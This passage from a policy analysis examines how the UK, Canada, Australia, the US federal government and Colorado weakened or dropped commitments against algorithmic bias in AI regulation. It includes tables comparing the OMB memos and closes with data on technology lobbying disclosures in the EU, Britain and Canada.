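The 2025 Act is an awkward example for him. With a few exceptions, the earlier rule prohibited companies and public bodies from making significant decisions about people solely by machine. The Act permits such decisions as long as people can learn about them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene, and it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The government had to take a bill through Parliament to loosen this binding protection, whereas removing bias from the institute's remit took one sentence in a press release. That difference is consistent with non-binding promises being easier to delete than legal duties.

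The institute's original role could have helped people use existing law. For example, a company might sell 1,000 employers a hiring tool based on an advanced AI model that slightly underrates older applicants. Any rejected applicant can bring a claim against the employer, but must first suspect that a machine was involved and then show a pattern that is invisible in a single case. A public test of the underlying model would have warned applicants and employers. The renaming left people's right to sue intact but removed a possible source of the evidence they need to use it.

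At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The government also plans "AI growth labs", in which firms could try out AI with some regulations suspended. Narayan told the human rights committee that the consultation had asked for views on red lines, and that human rights and workers' rights were among those he had most in mind. If those red lines become law in the final scheme, a British policy to promote AI adoption will include a substantive commitment to protecting rights.

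### A parliamentary committee asks for binding duties

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year on these questions. It received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with campaign groups, universities, regulators and companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta. In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee concluded that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps on some risks, "especially around national security". It found the danger to human rights greatest for groups that are already disadvantaged, such as Black and minority ethnic people, and gave the profiling of prisoners as one example.

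Its diagnosis differs from the government's on who should carry the burden. Under existing law, liability falls mostly on the organisation that uses an AI system. The committee thought that powerful developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to users who are often smaller and less able to find a fault. It asked for an AI bill that would impose duties along the whole chain, from design to use. In a summary of the report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the main parts:

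- a single independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing
- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- outright bans on some uses, with the details left to a public consultation
- an obligation to tell people when AI significantly affects them

The committee also wanted lighter rules for low-risk systems, and did not accept that its plan would hold back growth. Rijo counted 20 formal recommendations among the report's 59 numbered findings. One was that the bill should give full effect to the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed but not ratified. Narayan had told the committee in February that he saw no significant obstacle to implementing the treaty, though it would take a lot of work. He left open whether the treaty's duties would apply to all private companies.

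The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond. In *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, Open Rights Group and other campaigners and researchers complained that no response had appeared and feared that this reflected a systematic neglect of human rights. A delay of just over two weeks is weak evidence of that, especially when the government had a new prime minister and was also working on its AI plans. Its announcements that autumn are better evidence of its priorities.

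In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) made public safety his "non-negotiable priority" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". As examples of action on social harms, he cited bans on using AI to create intimate images without consent and on social media for under-16s, but no action on discrimination by automated systems. Both bans are binding rules that protect particular groups, so the government is willing to constrain technology companies in some areas.

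Even critics of light regulation now tend to put safety first. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the government's powers over advanced AI, including the lack of any power to stop a dangerous model. It covers digital rights in a short separate chapter.

Inclusion has fared better than fairness in British policy, but its meaning has narrowed. In 2023 DSIT suggested that the institute might build platforms for people to help train models and assess risks, and processes for "broader input into core development decisions", which would have given outsiders a say. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised to spread the benefits of AI to "every postcode" through jobs and training, and to spend £10 million a year on understanding how AI will change work. The two documents have different purposes, so this comparison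 is loose. But in evidence to the human rights committee from October 2025, a witness made a similar observation about the government's main adoption policy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The witness said the plan sets ambitious goals for adoption but does not mention human rights.

### Canada: a duty on bias that never took effect

Canada's government went much further than Britain's on paper. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The bill defined "biased output" as content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction from an AI system that put a person at a disadvantage, without justification, on any ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or disability. The definition covered indirect discrimination but excluded output intended to reduce a group's existing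 disadvantage.

A company responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to identify the risk of biased output, reduce it, monitor whether its measures worked and keep records. The minister could have demanded those records or ordered an audit. Fines for breaking these duties could have reached C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was higher. Unlike the British institute's remit, this draft contained a substantive commitment, because it specified who had to act and provided for checks and penalties.

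The bill also had serious weaknesses. The original version left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, though in 2023 the government proposed a list that included hiring and access to services. The official in charge of enforcement would have worked for the same ministry that promotes the AI industry. The duties did not apply to the federal government's own systems.

The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had the parliamentary session ended. Ending a session ends all unfinished bills. Parliament did not vote the bias rules down, so their loss does not by itself show that anyone in government wanted to drop them. The next government's choices are more informative, since it could have introduced the same text again.

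Mark Carney's government appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon. In his first speech in the post, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation and would concentrate more on economic benefits. In February 2026 he told the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that his coming strategy would have one principle, "AI for all", and three pillars called build, empower and protect (*Evidence*, 2026). "Build" covered computing power, including a $2 billion programme to give Canadian businesses and researchers access to it. "Empower" meant training, and turning research into "real-life adoption" and higher productivity. Under "protect", Solomon listed an AI safety institute founded in 2024, better privacy law and the safety of children online.

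Solomon still called for fairness, but for a different reason. The 2022 bill would have required companies to prevent unfair output because of its effect on the people subjected to it. In Solomon's account, fairness helps to create the trust that adoption requires. He told the committee that Canadians must be confident that people are using AI "safely, fairly and responsibly" if they are to get its full benefits. Both reasons can support the same rule, but Solomon's is weaker when an unfair system attracts little public attention, because the system then does little damage to trust.

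Solomon did not mention bias in his opening statement. He raised it later, when he described a meeting that morning with Black Canadians who work in technology and had "real concerns" about it. He was considering legislation that would, among other things, prevent built-in bias in automated decisions. This had previously been drafted as a duty with a fine attached, but was now a subject for discussion. At the same hearing, an opposition member quoted 160 critics who thought the public consultation on the strategy had favoured business interests.

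The strategy appeared in June 2026 under the title *AI for All*. Solomon had explained in February that the phrase meant AI would work for everyone regardless of region, background, age or income. This is a broad commitment to include people in AI's benefits, and it may matter more than an anti-bias rule to someone in a remote town without access to training. But it does not give anyone a claim against a company whose system treats them unfairly.

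Canada had some fairness rules before the 2022 bill, and they remain in force. Federal and provincial human rights laws prohibit discrimination, whatever technology an organisation uses. A Treasury Board directive also requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and test their data for bias before launch. The bill would have extended comparable duties to private companies, but it lapsed.

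A newer bill, C-36, returns to the subject of automated decisions. The privacy part of the 2022 package would have required companies to explain, on request, any automated decision that could significantly affect a person. Such a rule helps people understand their own case, but it is a weak substitute for a duty to look for bias. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to women more often than to men with the same finances. Each woman who asks might receive a true explanation, such as her short credit history, without learning about the pattern. Only someone who compares all the applicants can find it. Unless the new law makes companies do that, Canada has lost the main protection the 2022 bill offered.

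### Australia: ten guardrails and a plan without them

In September 2024 Australia's industry department published *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. It proposed ten obligations for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. They would have to test their systems before and after release, keep a human in control, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, give those affected a way to challenge the result, and keep records that an outsider could check. The tenth guardrail would require an assessment to certify compliance with the other nine. The government would have judged whether a use was high-risk partly by the danger to people's human rights and to groups as well as individuals, which could include discrimination. The department asked for views on three ways to make the guardrails binding, from amending existing laws to passing a new AI act.

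On the same day, the government issued a voluntary standard that companies could follow at once. Nine of its ten guardrails closely matched the mandatory proposal. The tenth replaced certification with a request that organisations consult the people their systems affect, with attention to diversity, inclusion and fairness. Australia's most explicit language on inclusion was therefore in the voluntary standard, even when the government was planning to regulate.

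Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the idea of mandatory guardrails. Much as Britain had, the government argued that the country already had strong laws that applied to any technology, and that existing regulators could enforce them. A new AI safety institute would watch for emerging risks and help identify gaps. The plan's three goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe.

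Several causes could explain the reversal. Ed Husic, the minister who had championed the guardrails, lost his post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. Technology companies had also opposed new regulation, but even without their lobbying, a minister could have cited the commission's advice to justify dropping the guardrails.

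However, the order of events weakens the government's argument. The commission had recommended that officials look for gaps in existing law before deciding. In its plan, the government chose to rely on existing law and left much of the search for gaps to regulators and an institute that had not yet opened. If they find that existing law does not cover some form of discrimination by AI, the government will have to restart work on a binding rule.

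Australia's plan kept inclusion, mainly as the goal of spreading the benefits of AI through training, wider adoption and better public services. Inclusion became less visible in the government's advice to companies. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six practices, whose headings no longer mention inclusion or fairness. A company that follows the advice to understand its system's impacts may still discover that the system treats some groups worse. The proposed mandatory rules would also have given people in those groups a way to challenge the result.

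## How federal policy changed in the United States

Starting in December 2024, federal agencies in the United States had to test many of their AI systems for discrimination. In April 2025, President Donald Trump's administration replaced the memo that required this testing. The new memo kept most of the general safeguards but dropped the requirement to compare a system's performance across groups. Officials also began to use the word "bias" to mean political slant.

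Most of these changes came through executive orders, which are instructions from a president to federal agencies. The next president can revoke them without asking Congress.

### Two presidents' orders on AI

In October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which included equity and civil rights as one of its eight guiding principles. The health department had 180 days to publish a plan for the automated systems that states use to run public benefits, covering checks for unjust denials, appeals to a human reviewer and whether the results were equitable. The labor secretary had a year to issue guidance on discrimination for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing secretary had to issue similar guidance on landlords' tenant-screening tools. Biden also made a commitment to inclusion, stating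 that workers needed "a seat at the table", including through collective bargaining.

Much of this was weaker than it sounds. Biden only "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their loan models for bias. Companies can also ignore guidance as long as they obey the underlying law. The order's firmest demand was that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies operate, write minimum practices for federal use of AI.

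Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which is less than two pages long.

| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Eight principles, from safety to civil rights | "Global AI dominance" |
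| What "bias" refers to | Worse treatment of some groups | Ideology built into AI systems |
| Public benefits | Plans to detect unjust denials | Nothing |
| Hiring and housing | Guidance on discrimination | Nothing |
| Workers | A say in how employers use AI | Nothing |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that revoking the 2023 order did not undo what agencies had already done under it. Trump therefore told his advisers to review all those actions and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the ones identified, where the law allowed. Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", though he did not name fairness rules as an obstacle. He also gave OMB 60 days to revise its memo.

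### The budget office's memo, duty by duty

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set minimum practices for any system that served as a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety, such as who gets a benefit. OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, which covers largely the same systems under a single label, "high-impact" AI.

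| Duty on agencies | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare performance across demographic groups | Required | No specific duty | Removed |
| Check whether other data stand in for race, sex or age | Recommended | No mention | Removed |
| Record any data about legally protected groups | Required | Required where applicable | Kept |
| Reduce unfair disparities | Covers unlawful discrimination, "harmful bias" and loss of equity | "Appropriate mitigations", with unlawful discrimination as an example of harm | Narrowed |
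| Monitor for discrimination after launch | A separate duty | Part of general monitoring, "where feasible" | Weakened |
| Consult affected communities | Required, including underserved communities | A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate | Narrowed |
| Tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | No specific duty | Removed |
| Let people opt out of AI decisions | Required in some cases | Only in pilot projects, when possible | Mostly removed |
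| Offer human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate | Kept |
| Assess impacts, with independent review | Required | Required | Kept |
| Stop using a system that breaks the rules | Required | Required | Kept |

The duties dropped in the 2025 memo are mainly those that would reveal discrimination. Suppose an agency's fraud model wrongly flags 8 in every 100 Black claimants and 4 in every 100 white claimants. Under the 2024 memo, the agency had to compare the groups, so it should have found the gap. Under the 2025 memo, it can test only the model's overall accuracy and use the model if the average is satisfactory. Claimants can still appeal, but the agency no longer has to tell them that a model was involved.

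Upturn (2023), a non-profit that works on technology and justice, cited large racial disparities in whom the Internal Revenue Service's models selected for audits. Testing had identified ways to reduce these disparities.

The 2024 memo was weaker in practice than it appears in the table. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply and could request extensions of up to a year. Each agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Upturn warned in its comments on the draft that such waivers could undercut the tests. The commitment was still substantive, because a named official had to carry it out and agencies had to stop using systems that failed. But it did not last long enough to show whether agencies would have honoured it.

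The 2025 memo also adds a requirement that someone at the agency sign each impact assessment to accept the risk, after seeing the independent reviewer's comments. This makes it easier to establish who approved a harmful system, even if nobody had to test it for discrimination.

### Shorter text or weaker protection?

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, traced both memos through a decade of work on civil rights and technology. They were surprised by how much survived, including the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public lists of systems in use and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems. One might have expected Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, to stress the damage, because she had contributed to the 2024 memo while working in Biden's White House.

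In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also saw continuity, calling the new policy a "refinement and iteration" of the old one. That fairly describes the management system, but it may not describe the treatment of fairness, because a government can keep every office and form while changing what officials look for.

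Some of the cuts may have been ordinary editing. The memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and merging two categories of AI made some passages redundant. Friedler and Selbst admit that it can be hard to tell whether OMB removed a sentence for brevity or for policy reasons, but they conclude that OMB probably weakened the protections against discrimination on purpose. Their best evidence is that the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared completely, since an editor who only wanted a shorter memo would probably have kept some of them.

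The administration publicly explained the changes as a way to speed up AI adoption. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House (2025)). This explains why OMB wanted fewer requirements, but not why it dropped the group comparisons and kept impact assessments, which also take time.

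An older law may explain part of what survived. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance that addressed bias. OMB's 2025 memo cites that act for a duty to mitigate "unlawful discrimination", which is narrower than bias. This partly supports the idea that promises are easier for governments to delete when no statute backs them. But M-24-10 was easy to remove even though it was binding on agencies, because a new budget director could replace it with another memo, and did, without needing Congress. Members of the public could not have defended it in court either, since neither a memo nor an executive order of this kind gives them enforceable rights.

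### What counts as unlawful discrimination

The phrase "unlawful discrimination" became more important later that month. American law recognises two main kinds. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* is using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

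Most algorithmic discrimination is disparate impact, since a model can disadvantage a group without using race or sex as an input. On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declares that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution and tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The administration argues that the threat of lawsuits pushes employers to balance racial outcomes, and so to treat individuals according to race.

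The order could not repeal the statutes that recognise disparate impact, including the main federal law on employment discrimination. Friedler and Selbst call the administration's position an incorrect statement of current law. But that position can still affect how an agency interprets the 2025 memo. In the hypothetical fraud model example, officials could find that the error rate is double for Black claimants and still conclude that nothing unlawful has happened, because nobody intended it. The duty would then cover very little of what AI systems do wrong, even though OMB's wording had not changed.

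### The standards agency and its risk framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance that companies use voluntarily. It also runs a consortium of outside researchers who help it test AI. In March 2025, NIST sent members a new version of the research agreement they sign.

According to Wired, NIST's earlier agreement with its partners had encouraged them to develop tools for finding and fixing models' discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth. The new one dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted and asked for work on "reducing ideological bias" instead. Members could still study discrimination elsewhere, and the old agreement had not required any of them to produce a fairness test. But the change affected what the government asked scientists to do with its support,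 so it might affect what evidence regulators and companies have in a few years.

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST's best-known publication on AI, is a guide for organisations that want to manage AI's risks. NIST developed it over 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organisations in industry, universities, civil society and government. The framework lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and recommends that organisations evaluate bias and document the results.

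The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its main policy on AI adoption, on 23 July 2025. In it, the White House instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also set a goal of faster AI use across government and the economy. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, described the plan as focused on deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls.

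More than a year after the White House ordered the deletion, NIST had not finished revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In late August 2026 NIST's website still listed the framework as "being updated", and the 2023 wording remained available for organisations to use. A copy of the text from July 2026 still included the most obvious target of the order, a recommendation that organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI's risks (NIST).

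The effect will depend on how broadly NIST reads its instruction. It could cut the recommendation on diverse teams and keep the advice to measure bias, which would leave most of the technical content intact. Or it could treat any mention of unequal outcomes as a reference to equity and remove it. An organisation following the revised framework might then test a model's overall performance without checking whether it works equally well for different groups.

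Even the original framework requires little, because NIST does not tell organisations how much risk to tolerate. Friedler and Selbst point out that an organisation with a high tolerance can follow the framework and do almost nothing. But other rules can give a voluntary framework legal force. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, for example, gave companies a possible legal defence if they found and fixed a violation while following the NIST framework. If NIST removed its advice on bias, companies could find such a defence easier to claim, even if state legislators had not voted for the change.

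### "Woke AI" and a new meaning for bias

On the day the Action Plan appeared, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the large language models that agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names DEI as an example of the dogmas it forbids.

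This is redefinition, because a supplier can now satisfy the demand for unbiased AI without checking whether its product treats groups equally.

| System | Biased in the older sense? | Biased in the newer sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud model that makes twice as many errors about Black claimants | Yes | The question does not apply |
| A chatbot that argues for one party's tax policy | Not necessarily | Yes |
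| A chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men | Yes | Not necessarily |

The order covers only language models, while many of the systems that decide about benefits, loans or bail are simpler. It does not apply to a fraud model, for example, which produces scores with no political content.

The administration's order cites real cases in which developers' adjustments distorted a model's answer, such as Google's Gemini producing pictures of America's founders as people of colour in February 2024. It argues that the government should be reluctant to regulate private models but need not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. This argument has some merit. A civil servant who uses a chatbot to research a policy should not get a slanted summary, and a few companies' choices can affect millions of conversations. The order also lets suppliers comply by disclosing the instructions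 they give the model, which would be useful under any government.

Critics reply that the order itself is not neutral. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI, although researchers study and debate both as they do other social questions. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid whatever current officials might consider woke, and those officials will change. Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, saw some common ground. She told the Associated Press for its 2025 article on bias in the tech industry that anyone worried about ideological bias has accepted that algorithms can be biased, as many researchers had been saying for years.

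The two meanings can also conflict. The Associated Press cited research in which image generators asked for a surgeon drew a white man about 98 per cent of the time, far above the real proportion. Correcting this makes the output more accurate, but the order also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, so the correction might look like a violation. Google's mistake with Gemini was to apply such a correction where it made no sense. A good test would distinguish the two cases by comparing the pictures with the facts. The order's demand for accuracy would allow such a test, but its language on DEI makes it riskier for a supplier to attempt a correction.

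The new commitment has a stronger formal sanction than the old one. Federal contracts must allow agencies to charge a supplier for the cost of shutting down a model if they end the contract over a breach of the principles. But OMB's guidance lets suppliers assess themselves, which is the weakness Hickok identified, so it is unclear how often agencies will impose this charge.

### Ideology, an election and the companies

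In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order. Republicans accused the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology in their July 2024 platform, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. The White House did not ask for public comments on the Action Plan until February 2025, so companies' comments cannot have caused the revocation. Private lobbying before the election could still have influenced the promise.

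The breadth of the campaign also points to ideology as the cause. Trump revoked Biden's general orders on racial equity along with the one on AI, and ended diversity programmes throughout the government. The same words disappeared from agencies that had no AI supplier to please. Technology lobbying could explain the AI changes only if it also explained these other deletions, or if AI were a special case that happened to look like the rest.

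In the Associated Press account, the companies look more like targets of the turn against "woke AI" than instigators of it. Google worked with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, on a scale of skin tones that helps cameras and image software recognise darker skin. Google had a commercial reason to do this, since it sells to billions of people with different complexions. In 2025 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee demanded records from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other companies about their past efforts to make AI fairer. Monk thought that improvements already in products would survive, but worried about funding for future work.

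That does not mean the companies defended fairness rules, since a firm can build better cameras voluntarily and still oppose a legal duty to test its hiring software. Industry and government also overlapped. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto" and one of the officials Trump chose to lead the review of Biden's policies. Sacks had criticised "woke AI", so his influence could reflect industry interests, ideology, or both.

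The evidence for industry influence differs from one change to the next:

- *Equity language in the OMB memo.* Suppliers gain from quicker purchasing, but there is little public sign that they asked OMB to drop comparisons between groups. The administration wanted equity language gone everywhere.
- *The order on "woke AI".* This gives suppliers new contract terms to meet, and makes some of their earlier work on bias a liability. It is hard to see it as something they wanted, though many adapted to it.
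- *Fewer state laws.* Here companies and the administration wanted the same thing. OpenAI and Google both asked for federal rules to override state ones in their comments on the Action Plan.

Large technology companies also lobbied the Biden administration, yet OMB issued M-24-10. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, the same companies would have lobbied her officials, and the memo's tests for discrimination would probably have stayed. The election determined whether these commitments survived, but lobbying may have had more effect on the details of what came next. Skadden told its clients that the requests for information planned under the Action Plan would give them "an opportunity to influence the details".

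### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

As federal protection shrank, state law became more important. In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on discrimination by AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and education. Developers and the companies using their systems would have to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most companies using these systems would also have to assess their impact every year, tell people about them, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible.

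This was a substantive commitment, and unlike either OMB memo, it applied to private companies. The state's attorney general could enforce it, but individuals could not sue under it. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination included unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so it covered unintended harm.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations about its effect on innovation and urged legislators to improve it before it came into force. Technology companies and business groups pressed for changes, while consumer and labour groups defended its main duties. The two sides failed to agree on a narrower version in a special session in August 2025. Legislators instead delayed the law's start by five months, from 1 February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another regular session to rewrite it but left Coloradans without the new protection in the meantime.

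Colorado offers stronger evidence of industry influence than the federal memos, because companies openly opposed specific duties and those duties were then postponed. But the governor had shared many of their concerns from the beginning. He might have sought a delay even if companies had lobbied less, though legislators who had just passed the law would have been harder to persuade.

Other states have narrower protections. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers on protected grounds. California's civil rights regulators applied their existing employment rules to automated decision systems in October 2025. A worker in Chicago therefore has a clearer claim against a biased hiring program than a worker in a state that relies on general discrimination law.

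### The fight over overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The ban covered "automated decision systems", so Colorado's duties would have been among the first affected. A later Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

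The vote shows that technology companies could not always get what they wanted from Congress, even with White House support. It does not show that 99 senators favoured rules on algorithmic discrimination. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the final effort to remove the ban, mainly wanted to protect children and musicians. Governors of both parties objected to losing their states' powers. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Fairness rules survived because their supporters were part of a much larger coalition against the ban.

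On 11 December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), in which he accuses Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and restrict some broadband funds for states that have them. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, the order relies on the threat of lawsuits and lost funding, and calls for a law from Congress that would override the states.

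The order singles out Colorado, claiming that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This argument connects the new meaning of bias to the old one by treating a correction for discrimination as a falsehood.

The administration's claim is right about some cases. If one group commits more fraud, a model forced to flag every group equally often will be less accurate. But correcting a disparity can make a model more accurate. The British welfare department's model, for example, would be both fairer and better at finding fraud if it wrongly flagged fewer older claimants. Colorado's definition covered only *unlawful* differences, and American law generally allows an employer to defend a practice that is necessary for the job. The claim is therefore much too broad as a description of what the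 state required.

The order's exceptions show its priorities. Trump asked for the proposed federal law to leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. He did not include state rules against discrimination by private companies. Under such a law, Colorado could still refuse to buy a biased model for its welfare office, but might be unable to stop a bank from using the same kind of model on its customers.

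Some members of Congress have instead proposed stricter rules. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024 and reintroduced with House colleagues in December 2025, would ban discriminatory algorithms in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. It would require independent audits before and after developers and users deploy a system for these decisions. The bill explicitly covers disparate impact and would let individuals sue, which neither OMB's memos nor Colorado's 2024 law allowed. Congress has not passed it.

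## Records of lobbying: meetings, spending and job moves

Public lobbying records can show that technology companies had access to governments that were changing their AI policies, but rarely what the companies asked for. A firm that met a minister "to discuss AI" may have wanted weaker rules on bias, stronger ones, or a faster connection to the electricity grid.

What governments disclose varies a good deal:

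| | Money spent | Officials contacted | Position taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, mostly in ranges | Commissioners, senior officials, members of parliament | Seldom in detail |
| Britain | No | Ministers and the most senior officials | A few words on the meeting's purpose |
| Canada | No | Senior officials and politicians | Subject only |
| United States | Yes, one total per quarter | Only the chamber or agency | Subject, sometimes a bill |

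### The EU: budgets that companies declare themselves

Organisations that lobby the EU enter their yearly lobbying budgets in its transparency register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, have added up the digital industry's entries every two years. Their totals were €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The 2025 total covers 733 companies and associations (TechCentral.ie, 2025), but the ten biggest spenders account for €49 million of it (Euronews, 2025).

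The €151 million is a cautious estimate because many companies declare a range, and *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* uses the lowest value in each. The figure also covers all of these companies' EU lobbying, including on advertising and app stores, not only AI.

A newer technology total, €73 million in LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), looks much lower, but it includes only the 23 companies and associations with budgets of at least €1 million. Their combined spending has risen by 58 per cent since 2020. LobbyControl found implausibly high figures in the register for at least 16 of the 189 corporate lobbyists that declared €1 million or more, and suspects some of the largest groups of declaring too little. The register is not legally binding, so the EU has little power to punish inaccurate declarations.

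The EU also publishes lists of meetings. Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (2025) reported that large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025. That is about three meetings every working day. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reported that AI was the most common topic.

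Budgets and meeting lists reveal little about lobbying through organisations that appear independent. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, describes how the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament a letter in the name of small businesses, advising them how to vote on a competition law. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing it. Google funded the council's work in the EU. The council told SOMO that it discloses this partnership on its website. A think tank funded by technology companies dismissed the idea that donors determine its conclusions as "intellectually insulting nonsense".

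### Britain: who ministers meet

British departments publish lists of the outside organisations that ministers and the most senior officials meet, but not what companies spend on lobbying. A separate register covers consultants who lobby for clients and excludes companies' in-house lobbyists.

The lists also leave out most meetings with special advisers, the political aides whom ministers appoint. Yet the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption found in *Levelling the playing field* (2025) that special advisers received 68 per cent of the event-related hospitality that outsiders provided to six departments.

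The charity then investigated AI growth zones, areas where the government promotes large data centres. It sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) covers July 2024 to June 2026 and has these main findings:

- 84 per cent of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations.
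- Ministers met two community groups, both after the government had decided to make their areas growth zones.
- Ministers and the two highest grades of civil servant met no environmental organisations.
- AI companies hired 38 ministers and senior civil servants.

*Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) gives a slightly different figure, 79.3 per cent, because it counts the organisations in ministers' meetings instead of the meetings. EuropeanPowell is a blogger who advised the charity on its investigation. The government told the Guardian that it welcomed environmental groups' views and that data centres should benefit the communities around them.

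Contact with politicians about AI has grown. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) records 42 contacts with British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and about eleven times as many three years later. The starting year makes the increase look more dramatic, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022 and few organisations had much reason to raise AI with a minister before then.

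### Canada: entries that name a subject and hide the position

Canada's register lists lobbyists, the companies they work for, the public bodies they contact and the subjects they raise. Companies do not have to disclose what they spend, so nobody can calculate a Canadian equivalent of the EU's €151 million. *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy*, a paper for the Balsillie School of International Affairs (Black, Wu and colleagues, 2026), shows how little the entries reveal.

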